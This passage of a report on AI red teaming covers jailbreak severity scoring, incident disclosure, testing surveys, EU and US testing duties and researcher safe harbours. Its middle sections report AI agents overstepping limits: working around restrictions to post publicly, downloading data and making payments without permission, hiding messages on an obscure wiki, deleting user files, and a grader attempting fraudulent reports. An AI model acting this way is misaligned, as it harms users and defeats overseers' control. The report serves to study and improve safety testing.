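| Ease of weaponization: how little work it takes to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Raters may raise the final level if the points seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

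In an invented example, two raters score two findings, giving each 0 to 4 points per criterion. Finding A is a public trick that works the first time and gets a model to spot a few old, well-known flaws. Finding B gets expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but it took a specialist months to discover, it needs skilled prompting, and only its finder and the developer know about it.

| Criterion | A, first rater | A, second rater | B, first rater | B, second rater |
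|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The raters differ by only one point on A's capability gain, yet the first dismisses A as informational and the second ranks it above B. Different weights could prevent that reversal, but small disagreements near zero will always matter because of the hard stop there. The second rater may not have checked whether weaker models can do the same, which was the main issue with Fable 5. Raters should therefore agree on the comparison models before scoring.

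They would probably still disagree about B. Its capability gain is lower if only some of its outputs work and only an expert can tell which, and judging that also requires expertise. Reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 crowd-worker study agreed only moderately on a simpler question, whether attacks had succeeded.

Scores also need a date because the right score changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but today the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects it.

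0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* includes "model impact radius" as a criterion, so a weak trick that works on many companies' models could rank higher there than on Anthropic's scale. The Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 proposal may bring the industry closer to one standard. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws.

### A model that worked for too long

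The long-running model that OpenAI paused during internal use went wrong without an attacker. According to the company's July 2026 account, it kept trying when restrictions blocked it, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It worked around its restrictions and posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but pausing the model could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the submission and six later record entries cite it.

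OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well as a task went on, so a model could follow a rule throughout a short test but break it after many hours. Safety controls also tended to check one action at a time, although a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result.

Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When it replayed some of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It also found that improvement on tests it built from the incidents led to safer behaviour in use, which is better evidence than test scores alone.

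Mowshowitz welcomed the decision to pause the model but compared patching one problem after another to "sitting on a time bomb". The concern is that each patch may remove the visible failures but leave their underlying cause in place. Training the model to remember instructions partly addresses this concern because it targets one underlying cause. A test built from known incidents can't show how many others remain.

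### Disclosures that came late

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks before its July account. Its later disclosures show why a few weeks without serious circumvention are weak evidence that the safeguards work.

OpenAI went public the day after the Hugging Face incident, but outsiders found other cases first. On 7 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Two days later, Fortune reported that agents had reached 12 more websites. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in publications such as system cards. It also acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases, according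 to SiliconANGLE.

OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework that month (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

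In one June case, which OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered that payment in September. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether to go ahead.

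The hospital case also exposed a weakness in training, because the task's automated grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. A grader that rewards such answers can teach a model to repeat them. On 6 October, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI has since improved its grading and extended misalignment monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

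On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies' first accounts were incomplete.

### Predictions and results

The table compares what testers knew about three models with what people later learned from use.

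| Model | What tests had indicated | What use revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak; narrow ones likely | A narrow jailbreak within three days; no universal one by 30 June |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Existing tests did not capture the later failures | Unauthorised actions during long tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More cheating on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had tested in the same setting | Deleted files and databases |

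OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers reports that the model deleted users' files and entire working databases without consent. It is an entry in a monitor that classifies press reports automatically.

Anthropic's prediction for Fable 5 was right, but nobody had agreed in advance how bad a narrow jailbreak would be. METR's result was a warning that GPT-5.6 Sol might overstep its instructions, but it did not indicate that users would lose data. Unlike OpenAI's deployment simulation, none of these tests predicted a rate that could be checked against later use.

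### Failures that nobody counts

User reports can't establish a failure rate because nobody knows how many attempts produced them. Five reported jailbreaks might come from 500 attempts or five million. A developer can count all its traffic but can't tell how much of it came from people trying to break the model. More reports after an update may mean that the model got worse or that more people were looking for failures.

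Attackers who succeed also have good reason not to report it. For accidents, though, a developer can estimate how many it has missed by comparing two sources. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents in a month, users report 20, and ten are on both lists. The monitor caught half of what users reported. If it catches half of all incidents, there were about 80, and 30 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because monitors and users both tend to catch the obvious cases.

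Privacy also limits the search. OpenAI reviews conversations for signs of a worsening mood only when users' settings let it use their data to improve its models, and people who opt out may use the models differently. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule gives it more to investigate, but it acknowledges that the rule is a real drawback with customers.

Public knowledge of incidents depends on what companies choose to publish. Of the 24 incidents from public sources in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. That share reflects how willing Anthropic is to publish, more than how often its agents fail. METR adds that the public accounts often contain too little detail to grade properly. Members of Congress asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said publicly that the company had refused to answer.

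All these methods work best when the developer controls the model. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours and bring it back with a new filter. But a developer that releases a model's weights can't see how people use their copies, make them install a fix, or take the copies back. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reports that open models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Once an open model can do whatever a jailbreak would unlock in a closed one, withdrawing the closed model no longer keeps that ability from attackers.

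## Surveys of testing practice and legal duties to test

Reports on single exercises can't show whether those exercises are typical, because developers choose which ones to describe. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to survey the field. "Security theater" means a visible precaution that reassures people without making them much safer.

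Feffer and colleagues were responding partly to a 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, that mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it with the same phrase OpenAI used a year later. They objected that this definition left open which risks to look for, who should take part, and what to do about the findings.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues searched public reports and news stories and found six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's on Bing chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on early versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

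The exercises had little in common. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to choose the next targets. Crowd workers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, but two developers described six or seven months of testing. Testers who were short of time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. Only three of the six reports gave examples of harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost.

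All six exercises found problems, and none stopped a release. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a model, while outsiders who might recommend blocking it lack the power to block it. They acknowledge that six exercises that companies chose to publicise are weak evidence about what happens in private. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 shows that internal tests can now stop a release.

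Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm studied. Of these, 69 covered harms that people might disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 covered harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private data. Fourteen covered both and two covered neither. They conclude that researchers spend too much effort on disputed harms. That conclusion depends on the sorting, which put bomb-making instructions in the disputed group because some people might accept them in some contexts. But a researcher may ask for such instructions only to see whether a safeguard holds, and that test works even if the instructions are in an encyclopedia.

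Feffer and colleagues saw value in red teaming, which in every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But they objected to presenting it as the answer to every safety concern, and drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. One question is what level of risk is acceptable. Answering it may be the best protection against security theatre, because an organiser who has not decided what would be unacceptable can present almost any result as reassuring.

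### Microsoft's 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team reports that simple attacks often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's internals, and sometimes better. Simple attacks are also cheaper and need no special access, so real attackers are more likely to use them.

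Some of the failures were outside the model. One product that processed video was open to attack because it relied on an outdated version of ordinary video software, a flaw that testing the model alone would not have revealed. Updating the software fixed the problem.

Other failures needed no attacker. Testers looked for gender bias by asking an image generator for people in roles such as secretary and boss, without mentioning gender. They labelled 50 images per prompt by hand, a sample large enough to detect a strong stereotype but not a slight one. Microsoft's team argues that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker forces the system to produce it.

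The team also tested Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Its developers did the later stages of its training only in English, yet its refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three. This is some reassurance about English-only tests, but the team warns the result may not hold for languages with less training data.

The published evidence is mainly five case studies that the team selected. The case studies show that these kinds of failure occur in real products, but not how often.

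### What developers disclose

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting a red-team exercise. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the disclosures of eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It judged them against the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers. One part of the comparison, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), covers testing by outsiders. Another, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), covers how much effort developers put into drawing out a model's abilities. It records, for example, flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores that allow five attempts at a task.

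Such details let readers judge how hard the testers tried. But the comparisons cover models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a developer can fully disclose a weak test.

Judges and fixes are harder to check. Wan and colleagues' 2026 review found that few research papers on red teaming developed their own definition of harm. Feffer and colleagues found that developers of public models often left out the details of their fixes, so readers could not tell whether the fixes worked.

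### Testing the model or everything around it

Majumdar and colleagues consider attacking a model too narrow a form of red teaming, even when the attack is well reported. They say red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone acted on it, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for faults in systems already built. They want red teams to examine seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

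For the maths tutor, the team would ask questions that it couldn't answer with a jailbreak test. It would first ask whether the school needs an AI tutor and what the tutor must never do. Later it might ask whether pupils come to rely on hints, whether teachers notice when the tutor gets worse, and what happens to pupils' records when the school stops using the tutor.

The best defense of narrow tests is that they are easier to repeat and to act on. If an AI tutor gives away answers to 30 of 100 problems, its developer can change it and run the same problems again. Pupils' overreliance on hints may be more important, but it's harder to measure, and the developer may not be the one who can fix it. Microsoft's team similarly distinguishes benchmarks, which make models easy to compare, from red teaming, which takes far more human effort but can discover new kinds of harm.

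Microsoft's video product and the deployment bug that one of Anthropic's bounty testers exploited both support the critique. But Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework, without trial evidence that broader red teaming prevents more harm. They also acknowledge that it would require organisational changes and new tools, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI. A sensible compromise is to use the broad review to choose what to test, and narrow tests to check whether the fixes work.

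### The EU's duty to test

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have this duty. Recital 114, one of the Act's explanatory passages, allows either internal or independent testing.

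The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific. Companies can follow it or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. For companies that sign up, its *Safety & Security Chapter* sets these requirements, among others:

- Tests must be valid and reproducible, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.
- Testers must match the ability of relevant attackers to draw out what the model can do.
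- Tests of safeguards must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.
- Testers must have adequate time and access, including a helpful-only model where appropriate.
- Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable.
- The company must send the EU's AI Office its results, its scoring methods, and at least five random examples from each relevant test.

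The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, as an example and not a fixed minimum. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which looks short by comparison.

The Code lists red teaming as one suitable method among several and does not specify a number of attempts, a judge or a maximum success rate. Two companies with equally robust models could therefore document their tests accurately and still report very different attack success rates because one allowed more attempts. The rule about matching relevant attackers favours allowing more attempts if those attackers would persist, but the company must first judge whether they would. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to the AI Office. This flexibility lets companies change their tests as attacks improve, but it makes their results hard to compare.

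The chapter applies to models, not the products built on them, but it requires companies to consider the systems in which others are likely to use a model. This partly answers Majumdar and colleagues' objection.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Access may matter most for the quality of testing, because the Commission can now test the model itself to check a company's results.

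### The American accord

The US government has preferred voluntary agreements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

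The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

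The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. This could be useful if they help to shape the standards, but Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments mentions adversarial testing. An auditor could commission a red team or simply confirm that a company follows its own rules. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning that treating red teaming as an audit may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses.

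| Question | EU Code of Practice | Dated US commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Must anyone attack the safeguards? | Yes, to the extent that safety depends on them | Not specified |
| Who tests? | Qualified staff and, with exceptions, outsiders | An internal team monitors safety; the auditor's tests are not specified |
| How large is the attack budget? | Enough to match relevant attackers, with no set number | Not specified |
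| Who judges success? | The company chooses and reports its method | Not specified |
| What result is acceptable? | The company sets and justifies its criteria | Not specified |

The government also tests models itself. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models for evaluations led by the testing centre CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In August, leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for such reviews, but Nolan (2026) reported that the government was keeping it from the public. In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have good reason to keep individual attacks secret, but if the rules are secret too, outsiders can't tell what a model has to withstand. The dispute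 over Claude Fable 5 had already shown how badly a company and the government could disagree about that.

Public US guidance on red teaming is broader. Majumdar and colleagues cite a NIST catalogue of security controls that includes exercises simulating attempts to break into an organisation's systems. They also cite CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which treats AI red teaming as one part of ordinary software testing. Both principles are consistent with the argument for examining whole systems, but neither determines how many attempts a jailbreak test should allow or how to score the replies.

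### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test a public model without an invitation may break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. In the United States, a company might also sue under laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections.

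These risks can affect which flaws people find. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may avoid the most dangerous subjects, or share findings only with close contacts. They also found that much of the research concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama, which researchers can download and attack without risking an account. This evidence comes from informal discussions with people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up.

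Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with two parts. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Under the technical part, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal after a suspension.

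The proposal bases protection on what people did, so anyone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would lose it, even if they claimed to be a researcher. That works for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but a company has to decide whether to act against a suspicious account while the activity is still going on. Approving testers in advance is therefore more practical for the riskiest tests, provided that the company does not control who gets approved.

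In early 2024, the existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion over who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

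In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security. A company that adopts the safe harbour authorises good-faith research and promises not to take legal action over that research. Under HackerOne's documentation, each company defines which of its systems the programme includes, so researchers still have to check before testing.

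The EU's Code forbids legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators who meet its conditions. Companies that sign it may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when a finding would materially increase the risk. These rules protect evaluators more than the terms OpenAI described in 2025, under which it approved what its outside testers published. But the rules appear in a section on evaluators whom companies select by published criteria, so they may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary account.

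Neither arrangement removes the risk of prosecution. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers concerns security research and is not law. Some tests can also be illegal themselves, especially those that make a model generate prohibited images. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours, which may need legislation.
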